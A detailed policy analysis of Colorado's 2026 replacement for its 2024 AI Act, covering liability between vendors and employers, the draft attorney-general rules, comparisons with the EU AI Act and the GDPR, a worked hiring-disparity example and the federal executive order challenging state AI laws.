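This package gave each side something it had lacked in August. Vendors no longer risked paying for their customers' mistakes. The Gazette reported that employers and schools had complained that the 2024 Act would penalize them for bias that originated in someone else's open-source system. Now their share of liability would depend on their own conduct. Consumer and labor groups got an explicit statement that developers could be liable under discrimination law, without which a vendor might have argued that it had never employed or rejected anyone. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO singled out this "path to hold developers accountable" in The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Furman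 told The Sum & Substance that she was particularly pleased with how the draft assigned liability and that it didn't create a new right to sue.

Removing the duty of care probably helped too. The companies then had less to fight over, because they were dividing responsibility only for discrimination that was already illegal.

The compromise had disadvantages for claimants. If the vendor in the example had gone out of business, the applicant might have collected only the employer's $30,000, unless existing law already made the two companies jointly liable. She would also have needed evidence of what each company did wrong. The 2024 Act would have produced some of that evidence, because the vendor had to describe its tests and the employer had to write an assessment and look for discrimination every year. The March framework dropped the requirement for those documents and left courts to apportion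 fault without them. A claimant could still have demanded the companies' internal records in a lawsuit, but the framework did not require either company to have studied the risk of discrimination.

### The reaction in the spring

The framework's supporters emphasized its practicality. Burrows told Coltrain and Klamann that the 2024 Act put "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses" and would have affected all of the dozens of companies his firm worked with. He invests in such companies, so he had a direct interest in the outcome. But startups that sold hiring or lending software had a real grievance, because the old law had no size exemption for developers.

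Roger Gose, the technology director of a school district in Garfield County and a member of the group, told The Gazette that small and medium-sized districts lacked the staff or money to comply with the old law. He said the new draft would let them be open with families without "unfunded mandates". His argument is persuasive for school districts, many of which would have been too large for the old exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees. It is not a reason for large employers and software companies to stop testing for discrimination as well. The group could have raised the exemption threshold or exempted schools from the heavier duties.

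Rodriguez made his most forceful case for testing in May, when he complained that the bill had "no testing, no requirements". He had been more favorable in March. On the day of the release, he told Colorado Public Radio (2026) that his core values were letting consumers know about a decision and giving them an opportunity to correct it, and the draft provided for both. The next day he told Axios that he saw areas that needed changes, but appreciated that the group was "not throwing the baby out with the bath water".

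Consumer and labor groups did not reject the deal or treat it as final. On 24 March, a week after the release, several organizations with people on the panel joined others to launch the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology. Towards Justice's *New Organization Will Protect Everyday Coloradans from Tech Overreach* (2026), which announced the launch, called for people to know when AI affects important decisions, to be able to challenge the results, and to have recourse when companies cause harm. It cited a Consumer Reports poll in which 72 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in job screening and interviews, and 66 percent with AI in screening for housing. This discomfort is a reasonable argument for telling people that a tool is in use, though it is not evidence of discrimination.

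The alliance's most specific complaint concerned health care. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who had served on the working group, said that health care organizations "shouldn't be able to hide their use of AI systems" when those systems harm people. The draft required the general notice to patients and, for financial assistance, the fuller disclosures. A hospital therefore could not have concealed that it used such technology, but it could have avoided telling a particular patient that a program had influenced her care. This left most of Fox's complaint unaddressed. He still supported the bill in May and warned senators that changes from outside the group could upset the compromise.

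The other doubts were about whether the deal would last. Titone pointed out that legislators had taken no part in it and could still change it. Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, another member of the group, called the path through the legislature "clear as mud". The members had not agreed on how to get the bill passed, although Furman and others hoped to stay united as lawmakers and lobbyists proposed amendments.

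Colorado Newsline described the bill that Rodriguez and other Democrats introduced in May as virtually identical to the working group's draft, apart from the right to cure. Legislators had less than two weeks left in the session, and the working group was asking them not to change a fragile agreement, so the decisive bargaining over the law had already taken place in meetings that were not fully public.

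## The law Colorado passed in May 2026 and the rules under it

Senator Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's record shows little opposition at any stage. Two Senate committees and the House Judiciary Committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, and one member of the House Appropriations Committee voted no. The full Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May. The House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May, compared with 22 House votes against the original law in 2024. Because the House had amended the bill, the Senate voted again on 12 May, with the same result. Polis signed it on 14 May.

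Some supporters thought the bill was too weak. Rodriguez wanted testing requirements, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative wanted hospitals to disclose more. Representative Titone, who had removed her name from the August 2025 delay bill in protest, signed on to this one.

They had reason to support the new law and settle for notices and explanations from January 2027 if they doubted that the much stricter 2024 Act would ever apply. Without a new law, the 2024 Act would have taken effect on 30 June, but legislators had already postponed it once, and it had faced a lawsuit in federal court since April.

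### How the Act differs from the March framework

The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly follows the working group's draft closely, but some small changes in wording have large effects:

| Subject | March framework | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cure a violation | 90 days, with no end date | 60 days, until the right ends on 1 January 2030 |
| After a cure | No civil penalties, but the attorney general could seek a court order | Provides for a lawsuit only if the company fails to cure |
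| Human review | The person "may request" it | The deployer "shall provide" it on request, still only to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Correction of wrong data | After any covered decision | Only after an adverse outcome |
| Contract clauses that shift liability for a company's own discrimination | Void "to that extent" | Void |
| Health care organizations, except as employers | Exempt from the whole law apart from certain notices | Exempt from most of it, but not from the section on liability |
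| Products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees | Drug makers' research exempt | Medical devices and research on them also exempt |
| Rules the attorney general must write | On explanations | On explanations, correction and human review |

The shorter cure period makes the Act stricter, as does a new condition that lets the attorney general decide whether a violation can be cured. For example, an employer that forgot to explain a rejection can still send the explanation, but the attorney general could refuse a cure period to a landlord that gave no notice before using a screening tool, because it is too late to give that notice. But the Act dropped the sentence that allowed a court order after a successful cure, so a company that fixes its violation within 60 days can apparently avoid a lawsuit, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

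The attorney general must also report to legislators every January, starting in 2028, on how many actions the office filed, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies missed the deadline to cure. These figures would show whether companies treat the cure period as permission to wait until someone complains. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure and expires with it, so legislators will get only two reports.

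The change to human review is a limited improvement. Under the March framework, an employer had to tell a rejected applicant how to request a review "if available". The Act omits those words and requires the employer to respond to the request. It still doesn't define "commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of rejected applicants will probably rely on that phrase.

The Act narrowed the right to correct data but secured it for employees and job applicants. For example, a tenant who gets the apartment on normal terms can't use the Act to fix an error in her file, although the state's privacy law may help her. The March framework tied corrections to the privacy law, which generally doesn't protect people as employees or job applicants. The Act states that this exclusion does not apply, which removes an argument employers could have used against applicants.

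The Act kept the working group's rule on prices and other terms but stated it more clearly. A decision about whether someone gets a job, home or loan is covered without further conditions. A decision about price or other terms is covered only if it is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny the person's access. Pay appears in both parts of the definition, so software that cuts an employee's wages would probably be covered even if she keeps the job. The employment rules apply only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, so a delivery app that drops a driver who is genuinely an independent contractor would not owe the driver an explanation.

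The Act omits the words "to that extent" from the March framework's rule on contract clauses, which could affect vendors. Suppose a vendor's standard contract makes each customer reimburse it for every legal claim involving its hiring tool. Under the March framework, a court would have struck out the part covering the vendor's own discrimination and enforced the rest. Under the Act, a customer could argue that the whole clause is void, including the part covering data breaches. The vendor could reply that the Act does not otherwise affect commercial contracts, but writing separate clauses would be safer.

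### The exemptions

The Act keeps most of the March framework's exemption for health care organizations, but it no longer exempts them from the liability rules. If a hospital's scheduling or billing tool discriminates, a court can therefore divide the blame between the hospital and the vendor. The Act also limits the exemption to health care providers that operate from a location in Colorado. Unlike a Denver hospital, an out-of-state telehealth company that uses software to turn away Colorado patients would owe them the full explanation.

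The new exemption for medical devices that the FDA oversees covers the product regardless of who uses it. The exemption may become more important as hospitals buy more diagnostic software.

A less visible change concerns facial recognition. The March framework excluded fraud prevention from the law but still covered facial recognition unless its only purpose was to confirm a person's claimed identity. The Act keeps this limit only in the paragraph on economic sanctions. Fraud prevention now has its own paragraph without the limit. On a plain reading, a benefits agency could search a database of faces for suspected fraud and stop someone's payments without owing them an explanation under this law. Nothing in the text suggests that legislators intended this, and it may have happened when drafters split one long paragraph into three.

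The exception for chatbots became slightly narrower, because the Act now rules it out if the product is intended "by a person" for consequential decisions. A recruiter who uses a general chatbot to pick the best résumés is such a person, so it is harder for the employer to claim the exception. But the Act still doesn't state whose intent determines whether the exception applies.

### Where the law begins to apply

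The Act left much of the law's scope for the attorney general to decide. It requires rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027 and permits rules on the meaning of "materially influence". The attorney general's office, formally the Department of Law, took informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August. It had planned to circulate a revised interim draft by 23 September, but that draft is dated 6 October, less than three weeks before the public hearing. There was no sign of final rules by early December.

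The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "de minimis", the term for a factor too trivial to bring a tool under the law.

Under Standard 1, the department's lower threshold, a factor is trivial only if it has a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. A score that makes up 10 percent of an applicant's rating would probably count as more than trivial, even though other factors matter more. Under Standard 2, the higher threshold, any factor that isn't "substantial" is trivial. An employer could then argue that the 10 percent score falls outside the law because interviews and references played a much larger role.

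The 2024 Act also used the term "substantial factor," but there it made the law broader, whereas in the 2026 rules it would exclude tools that the older definition covered.

Both versions also presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if the tool ranks, scores or otherwise assesses a person, the decision-maker reviews the output or uses it to screen information, and the decision is consistent with the output. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing the software's low score, the employer has to show that the score didn't materially influence the decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, these conditions fit most résumé-ranking software and structured interview scoring products.

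The two versions differ mainly in what it takes to rebut the presumption, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) points out. For a hiring tool, they would probably work like this:

| What the recruiter does | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Opens only the top 20 applications and rejects the rest unread | Covered | Covered |
| Sees the score, reads the whole application and agrees with the score | Probably covered | The employer can probably rebut the presumption |
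| Records her own judgment before she sees the score | The employer can rebut the presumption | The employer can rebut the presumption |
| Rejects an applicant whom the tool recommended | The presumption does not apply | The presumption does not apply |

The second row is likely to be the most contested, because many careful recruiters work that way. The lower threshold gives employers a reason to have recruiters write down their own view before they see the score, which also helps keep them from relying too much on the software. Under the higher threshold, an employer can point to the recruiter's training, her authority and the other documents she read. Those things are easy to document, but they don't show whether the score changed her mind.

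Technology companies wanted an even higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that the statute's threshold was far lower than that of California's rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the department to choose Standard 2 in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*.

The department did so in the October draft, according to the Chamber's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). That draft kept the presumption but listed more ways to rebut it, such as evidence that the company had consistently applied a fixed cutoff.

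This choice is hard to reconcile with the statute, and it will narrow the law considerably if the final rules keep it. In ordinary usage, a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. The Act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", which suggests that legislators meant to leave out only minor uses. The Chamber argues that several other parts of the October draft go beyond the statute's text, but the standard it supports is also hard to reconcile with that text.

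### What a rejected person would learn

In other respects, the draft rules would widen the law. Like the March framework, the 2026 Act dropped the 2024 Act's requirement to give the main reasons for a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore that requirement. Companies would have to state the main reasons specifically, and a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough.

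In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because of a tool's prediction. The landlord would have to tell her that she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. In another, a school that awards half a scholarship would name the student's income, bank statements and high school grades as the reasons. If missing information led to the result, the company would have to specify what was missing, but it wouldn't have to consider new information until the person asked for human review.

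The draft also interprets unfavorable terms broadly. In another example, a landlord sets a $2,500 deposit for an apartment when other tenants' deposits for apartments of that size ranged from $1,500 to $2,500. The draft treats this as an adverse outcome that requires an explanation, without discussing whether the extra money was likely to prevent the tenant from renting the apartment.

Companies would also have to disclose inferences. In one example, an employer rejected someone because software inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and location. Few employers would want to put that in a letter, since it could help her lawyer investigate discrimination. The duty to disclose might lead some to stop using such inferences, which would be a larger benefit than the letter.

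A company would violate the rule if it couldn't accurately explain why the tool influenced the decision. An employer that ranks applicants with a complex model would have trouble complying if the vendor couldn't reliably explain its rankings. The draft could keep the least explainable tools out of consequential decisions, although the Act doesn't ban any tool.

The attorney general may not have the power to require all this. The Act requires rules to "clarify and implement" the explanation, and legislators wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information". A person can hardly understand a rejection without a reason for it. But the 2024 Act required reasons, and legislators left that requirement out of the new Act. A company that challenged the rule would have a plausible case.

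The August draft also has a gap that could affect many job applicants. An employer that must send a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, for instance because it used a background report, could add information about the tool, the data and the applicant's rights to that notice instead of sending the separate explanation. In the draft's example, software chooses 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the other 77 receive the federal notice. That notice identifies the company that supplied the report but generally doesn't have to give the employer's reasons. The statute is stricter. Its provision on federal notices mentions only creditors, and it requires the notice to meet the statute's own requirements too.

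An applicant who received a full explanation would still learn little about how the tool treats other people. She might learn why she scored 40, but not whether older applicants usually get that score. The August draft allows companies to publish the range of scores and the share of people who received each result, but doesn't require it.

### Whether vendors must disclose their tests

The department also raised the possibility of bringing back part of the 2024 Act's approach to testing. The 2026 Act, like the March framework, requires vendors to disclose only known limitations. In its August notice, the department asked whether vendors should have to describe their tests and the results, and to say so if they did no testing.

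Such a rule would let a hospital or a large employer compare vendors, though it would not force anyone to test. Vendors that had to admit to selling an untested hiring tool might start testing. The rule would also give a court some evidence for dividing blame between a vendor and an employer. The August draft was less demanding. Under it, a vendor's instructions "should" explain how to monitor the tool, including by analyzing aggregate data where appropriate. Aggregate data can reveal a disparity between groups, but neither the Act nor the August draft requires the employer to look for one.

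In its notice, the department also considered employers that hire from a staffing agency's shortlist without using the software that produced it. The Act doesn't specify who must notify and answer the rejected applicants, so the employer and the agency could each claim the other is responsible. The department asked whether the employer should be responsible for everything and whether the agency should have to help.

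### The fight over the October draft

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the hearing on 26 October, businesses in technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general to revise the rules. They were worried about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare.

The Chamber asked for the duties in the rules to start at least twelve months after the rules are final. Its concern about timing is fair, because if the final rules appear in December, companies will have only weeks to write letters, build web forms and train reviewers. But the statute Polis signed in May requires explanations and human review from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general can't move that date. Delaying details such as delivery methods and font sizes by a few months would do rejected applicants little harm, while delaying explanations and human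 review by a year would harm them much more.

The Chamber correctly objects that a trained reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons, so a decision that matches the output doesn't prove influence. But the presumption only requires the company to produce evidence, and only the company has any. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove influence by reconstructing what a recruiter was thinking months earlier. The Chamber would replace the matching test with one based on the reviewer's expertise, authority and independent work, which would make it easier for a company to describe routine approval as independent judgment.

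The dispute over data sources affects whether people can correct errors. The October draft requires companies to name each source, including data brokers and courts, and presumes that they know where their vendors got the data. The Chamber wants to let companies list categories such as "public records" instead. A tenant whose file contains another person's eviction needs to know which broker supplied it, and she can't learn that from a category. The statute also lists "sources" separately from "categories". The Chamber has a better argument against the presumption, because the Act limits this disclosure to information the company receives from the developer.

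The Chamber raised similar concerns about a fifteen-day deadline for listing every outside company that holds the relevant data, and about giving people their scores. It fears that competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to work out how a model operates. That worry is reasonable for fraud detection, which the Act already largely excludes, but less convincing for a tenant's own risk score.

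Human review is also in dispute. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, said the August draft expands the right to human review by emphasizing the reviewer's independence and authority to override the software. The Chamber considers the October version too prescriptive. But the statute already requires a reviewer who looks at the primary evidence and doesn't default to the tool's output, so rules that explain this requirement in some detail would be a normal use of the rulemaking power.

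The Chamber also wants the department to estimate what compliance will cost. That would be useful, because people have argued over Colorado's laws since 2024 with few figures. According to the Colorado Attorney General, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's publication in the state register. The Chamber's request covers only the costs to businesses, but a fair estimate would also count the value of corrected errors and reversed decisions, which is harder to measure.

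Consumer groups thought the rules were too lenient. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments on the day of the hearing. They called the draft a positive step, but EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of its provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The choice of Standard 2 supports her concern, because an employer that stays outside the definition owes an applicant none of the notices or explanations.

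### Who will enforce the law

Phil Weiser, the attorney general whose office wrote the draft rules, won't enforce them for long, because he won the governor's race on 3 November and will replace Polis in January (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Jena Griswold, the secretary of state, defeated the Republican Michael Allen in the race to succeed Weiser, according to KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026).

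This handover makes one of the Chamber's complaints more serious. Instead of granting a grace period, Weiser's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement decisions. Griswold will soon make those decisions, and she could enforce the rules more strictly than Weiser promised or start a new rulemaking to change them. Weiser will be able to sign or veto any bill that amends the law. He has supported rewriting Colorado's AI law since June 2024, when he signed the open letter with Polis and Rodriguez.

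Griswold will have little money set aside for the work. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming the Act would require 0.4 of a full-time position. The department can use its other consumer protection staff, and one well-chosen case against a large vendor could change the behavior of many employers. But the law covers decisions in seven fields, and rejected applicants can't themselves sue over a missing notice. Unless legislators provide more money, the office will probably depend on complaints, which people can't make about tools they don't know exist.

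## Whether the new framework is a retreat from the EU model

All four texts apply special rules to decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and public benefits. They differ mainly in what a company has to do before anyone complains. The EU column describes the law as amended in July 2026, but the law's duties for hiring and credit tools don't start until December 2027.

| | EU AI Act | 2024 Act | March framework | 2026 Act |
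|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list, including social scoring | None | None | None |
| Classification by use | Eight areas, plus AI in regulated products | Eight areas | Seven areas | Seven areas |
| Duty of care | No general duty | Developers and deployers | None | None |
| Risk management | Providers | Most deployers | None | None |
| Impact assessment | Some deployers, mainly in public services, credit and insurance | Most deployers, at least yearly | None | None |
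| Approval or registration | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider, and a public database | None | None | None |
| Reporting to a regulator | Serious incidents and risks | Discrimination, within 90 days | None | None |
| Notice | That a tool helps make the decision | Before the decision, with the tool's purpose | General notice | General notice, before use |
| Explanation | The tool's role and the decision's main elements, on request | Main reasons | The decision and the tool's role | The same, but draft rules add main reasons |
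| Human review | Human oversight of the system, but no personal right to a review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | If commercially reasonable |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for most breaches, more for banned uses | Up to $20,000 per violation | The same, after 90 days to cure | The same, after 60 days to cure until 2030 |

### How European the 2024 Act was

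The 2024 Act had already left out much of the EU's model, including a general list of banned uses. For example, the EU bans emotion recognition at work, and the European Commission reads that ban as covering recruitment. An employer in Dublin therefore can't use software that rates candidates' emotions in video interviews, whereas a Denver employer could have used it under the 2024 Act if it met the duties for high-risk systems.

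Colorado's 2024 Act didn't require approval or registration. Once a Colorado vendor had its documentation ready, it could have sold a hiring tool without a conformity assessment or an entry in a public database. The Act also had only one regulated tier, plus a duty to tell people when they were interacting with AI, whereas the EU sorts uses into several tiers.

Like Connecticut's bill, Colorado's 2024 Act focused on discrimination and took its duty of care from American negligence law. It also made the deployer run the risk management system, a job the EU Act gives to the provider.

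The two laws shared a method. Legislators chose the highest-stakes uses, and companies then had to look for risks in advance, record what they found and report serious problems to a regulator. The March framework kept the choice of high-stakes uses but dropped the duties to look for risks, and the 2026 Act did not restore them.

Some of the vendor's paperwork still resembles what the EU requires. Under the August draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law, a vendor would have to list the types of decisions its tool is meant for and those it is unsuitable for, much as an EU provider defines a product's intended purpose. A company that builds its product on another firm's covered tool would have to obtain that firm's documentation and pass it on to customers that configure the product themselves. But these documents only have to describe limitations the vendor already knows about, while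 an EU provider has to look for limitations.

### The resemblance to the GDPR

The rights that remain in Colorado's law resemble those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask an organization for her data and its source. If the organization made an automated decision about her, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where she consented or where a contract makes the processing necessary, but she can then still ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the decision.

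Colorado's rights to an explanation, access to data and human review are similar to rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though each law is broader in some respects. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, while Colorado's rights also apply when a human makes the decision, as long as the tool materially influenced it. The EU's Court of Justice reduced that difference in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

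In other respects the GDPR is stronger. It doesn't limit human review to what is commercially reasonable, and it lets people go to court themselves. Article 22 also bars companies from making such decisions by machine alone unless an exception applies, and Colorado has no equivalent rule.

The GDPR also regulates risk. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, such as the systematic automated evaluation of people as a basis for significant decisions. The 2026 Act therefore resembles only part of the GDPR.

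### The privacy and credit laws behind the new rights

Colorado already had a more complete version of this model in the Colorado Privacy Act and its rules, which cover profiling for decisions about such things as loans, housing and insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a company has to publish the logic it uses and state whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. People can opt out. The company must honor that choice if the decision is fully automated or a human only reviews it, but it can refuse if a human is more closely involved.

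The privacy act also requires a data protection assessment for profiling that presents a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. A large landlord that screens tenants with software may still have to assess the risk of discrimination, even though the AI law no longer requires it.

The privacy act limits how much the state gave up, but it has large gaps. It generally excludes job applicants and employees, and it exempts many banks. The firm also notes that the 2026 Act doesn't explain how its duties fit with the privacy rules on profiling. A landlord could have to send people two overlapping sets of notices.

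Federal credit law offers an older model for the letter sent to a rejected person. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender must give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Colorado also gives deployers 30 days, and the August draft rules copy the federal standard for stating reasons almost word for word.

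Colorado's right to correct data has a precedent in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people dispute errors in the reports that lenders, landlords and employers use. Lenders therefore have decades of experience with most of what the 2026 Act requires of them. The change is larger for employers and landlords, because the federal credit laws require them to give notice mainly when they rely on an outside report.

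But besides requiring letters, credit law makes most mortgage lenders report the outcome of each application along with the applicant's race and sex, so regulators and researchers can compare approval rates. Colorado's 2026 law doesn't require similar reporting.

### Retreat, refinement or a change of model

Several law firms' accounts support calling the new law a retreat. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes it "dramatically narrows the scope of new duties" on companies. Shook, Hardy & Bacon called the March framework a near-total rewrite that moved the compliance burden from assessments before use to steps after a bad decision.

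*Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) takes the opposite view. The June article, from the PYMNTS-owned trade publisher Competition Policy International, summarizes an analysis by the law firm Mintz and argues that the new law covers more technology than the old one and that its overall theme is governance.

The argument about technology is good. The 2024 text defined an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. A tenant-screening program that only adds and subtracts points arguably infers nothing, but the 2026 definition would probably cover it.

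The new law also protects more people. The 2024 Act covered only Colorado residents, but the 2026 Act covers anyone a company is evaluating for an opportunity in Colorado, such as a Kansas resident applying for a job in Denver.

The article is less convincing when it describes "materially influence" as a broader test than "substantial factor". Any AI output that affects an outcome was capable of altering it, so the new test can't cover an output that the old test would have missed. The article correctly notes that Colorado's test is broader than California's, but this doesn't show that it is broader than Colorado's old test.

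A bigger problem with the claim about governance is that the 2026 text contains no duty for organizations to "assess potential harms", which the article describes as a requirement. A careful employer will probably have to list its tools to work out which ones need a notice, and it may find problems along the way. But an employer that sends accurate notices complies with the Act even if it never looks for problems.

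A third reading is that Colorado changed models, which fits Mayer Brown's comparison of the March framework with privacy statutes. This reading most accurately describes what the law now contains. Zweifel-Keegan, who compares the 2026 Act with California's privacy rules, likewise calls it narrower than its predecessor but says it still has "operational significance" for the systems it covers.

The phrase "change of model" can overstate what Colorado gained in exchange for what it removed. The new framework adds a few things, including a clearer statement that vendors can be liable for discrimination and a definition of proper human review. But the 2024 Act already had notices, explanations, correction and appeals, and legislators weakened some of these when they removed the preventive duties.

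The new framework retreats from the EU model on the duties to look for discrimination in advance. The retreat is smaller than it may appear, because Colorado had never adopted the EU Act's bans, conformity assessments or general protection of health and safety. It also differs from the EU's own changes in 2026, which postponed the high-risk duties but kept most of them. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the EU amendments as a broad pause.

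Because of the delay, between 1 January and 2 December 2027 a rejected job applicant in Denver will have a right under an AI law to learn what role a tool played in the decision, while an applicant in Dublin will have to rely on the GDPR.

### One hiring tool under four sets of rules

Suppose an employer with 300 workers buys a tool to screen applicants for a sales job. A hundred men and a hundred women apply. The tool recommends 60 of the men and 36 of the women, and the employer interviews only the people it recommends.

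The selection rate is 60 percent for men and 36 percent for women, a ratio of 0.6. Under a guideline adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to recommend 48 women. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, because if the tool were equally likely to recommend men and women, a difference this large in groups of this size would occur less than once in a thousand times.

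Someone ought to investigate this ratio, though it doesn't prove that the tool is illegal, because the tool might measure something the job requires. Sixty-four women were rejected, and any one of them would be told something different under each set of rules.

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the employer has to tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to help make hiring decisions. If she asks, and the rejection affects her significantly enough, it also has to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to tell her the ratio.

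The vendor has to examine its data for bias and test the tool before selling it. It would probably compare results for men and women, but with its own test data, and the Act doesn't set a ratio. This employer has to monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions, and would have to calculate the 0.6 figure for its own applicants only if those instructions called for it. As an ordinary private company, it doesn't have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment.

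Under the 2024 Act, a rejected applicant would have learned the main reasons for the decision, how and how much the AI tool contributed to it, and what type of data the tool used and where that data came from. She could have appealed to a human if that was technically feasible.

The yearly review for algorithmic discrimination would probably have led the employer to compare the rates for men and women. Of the four texts, only the one with this review would, in practice, have required someone to calculate the ratio for these 200 people.

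The applicant still wouldn't have seen the result of the employer's review, because the employer didn't have to publish it and the Colorado General Assembly kept the state's open records law from applying to the impact assessments and related records that companies gave the attorney general. The employer would have had to report the result only if the employer itself concluded that the difference was unlawful. Because the review was yearly, the tool could also have screened applicants for months before anyone noticed the difference.

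Under the March framework, a woman rejected for a job would have seen a general notice that the employer used automated technology. Within 30 days of the rejection, she would have received a description of the decision and the tool's role in it. She could have asked for the tool's name, developer and data sources, and requested human review. Neither the tool's vendor nor the employer would have had to compare the results for men and women.

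The 2026 Act clearly covers the tool, since the employer interviews only the people the tool recommends. She gets roughly the same information, and again nobody has to calculate the ratio. The employer must offer her a human review if she asks for one and it is commercially reasonable. If the final rules follow the August draft, she will also learn the main reasons for the decision and any score behind it.

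Human review could help her but would do little to change the pattern. If the reviewer decides the tool was wrong about her and invites her to an interview, the women's selection rate rises to 37 percent and the ratio to about 0.62. Raising the ratio to 0.8 would take 12 successful reviews among the 64 rejected women and none among the 40 rejected men. A good reviewer who saw many of these files might notice that the tool kept making the same mistake about women, but the Act doesn't require the reviewer to look for that.

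### What discrimination law still requires

The employer could still be breaking the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The rejected woman would have to show that the tool caused the disparity. The employer would then have to show that the tool was related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer did so, she could still win by showing that it had refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less effect on women.

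Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act also covers smaller employers, and state courts often look to federal cases when interpreting it.

The 2026 Act preserves these claims, and the woman can also bring her state claim against the vendor if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended.

None of these laws directly requires the employer to calculate the ratio. The 1978 federal guidelines came closest. Under them, employers with 100 or more workers were supposed to check at least once a year whether their hiring for each job had an adverse impact. But guidelines are weaker than a statute, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That order doesn't prevent the woman from suing under Title VII herself after filing a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

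The possibility of such a lawsuit gives the employer a reason to test the tool, but it may also discourage testing, since a recorded ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The 2024 Act would have required the review regardless, but the employer can now skip it to avoid finding out.

Her main difficulty would be finding out that there was a pattern. Colorado law requires employers to keep application forms and other hiring records for five years, so her lawyer could probably reconstruct the ratio during a lawsuit, if the records show which applicants were women. The records the 2026 Act requires would help less. The statute's examples are version numbers, change logs and notes on changes made to reduce risks, with no mention of results by sex.

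## The federal challenge to Colorado's law

The Trump administration attacked the same part of Colorado's law that the state dropped in 2026, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Colorado's law is the only state law the order singles out. According to the order, the ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

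For example, a lending model might accurately predict more defaults in one ethnic group. On this view, a lender that adjusted the scores to narrow the gap would make them less true. The order gives no example of this happening in Colorado, where the law had not yet taken effect.

Trump gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
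- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce also had to bar states on that list from part of the money in a federal broadband program, as far as the law allows. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
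- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had the same 90 days to explain when its statute preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

None of this displaced Colorado's law. The Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them take precedence over state law. A president can't create any of these by executive order. Trump's order calls for a national standard made with Congress and presents the other steps as measures the administration will take until one exists.

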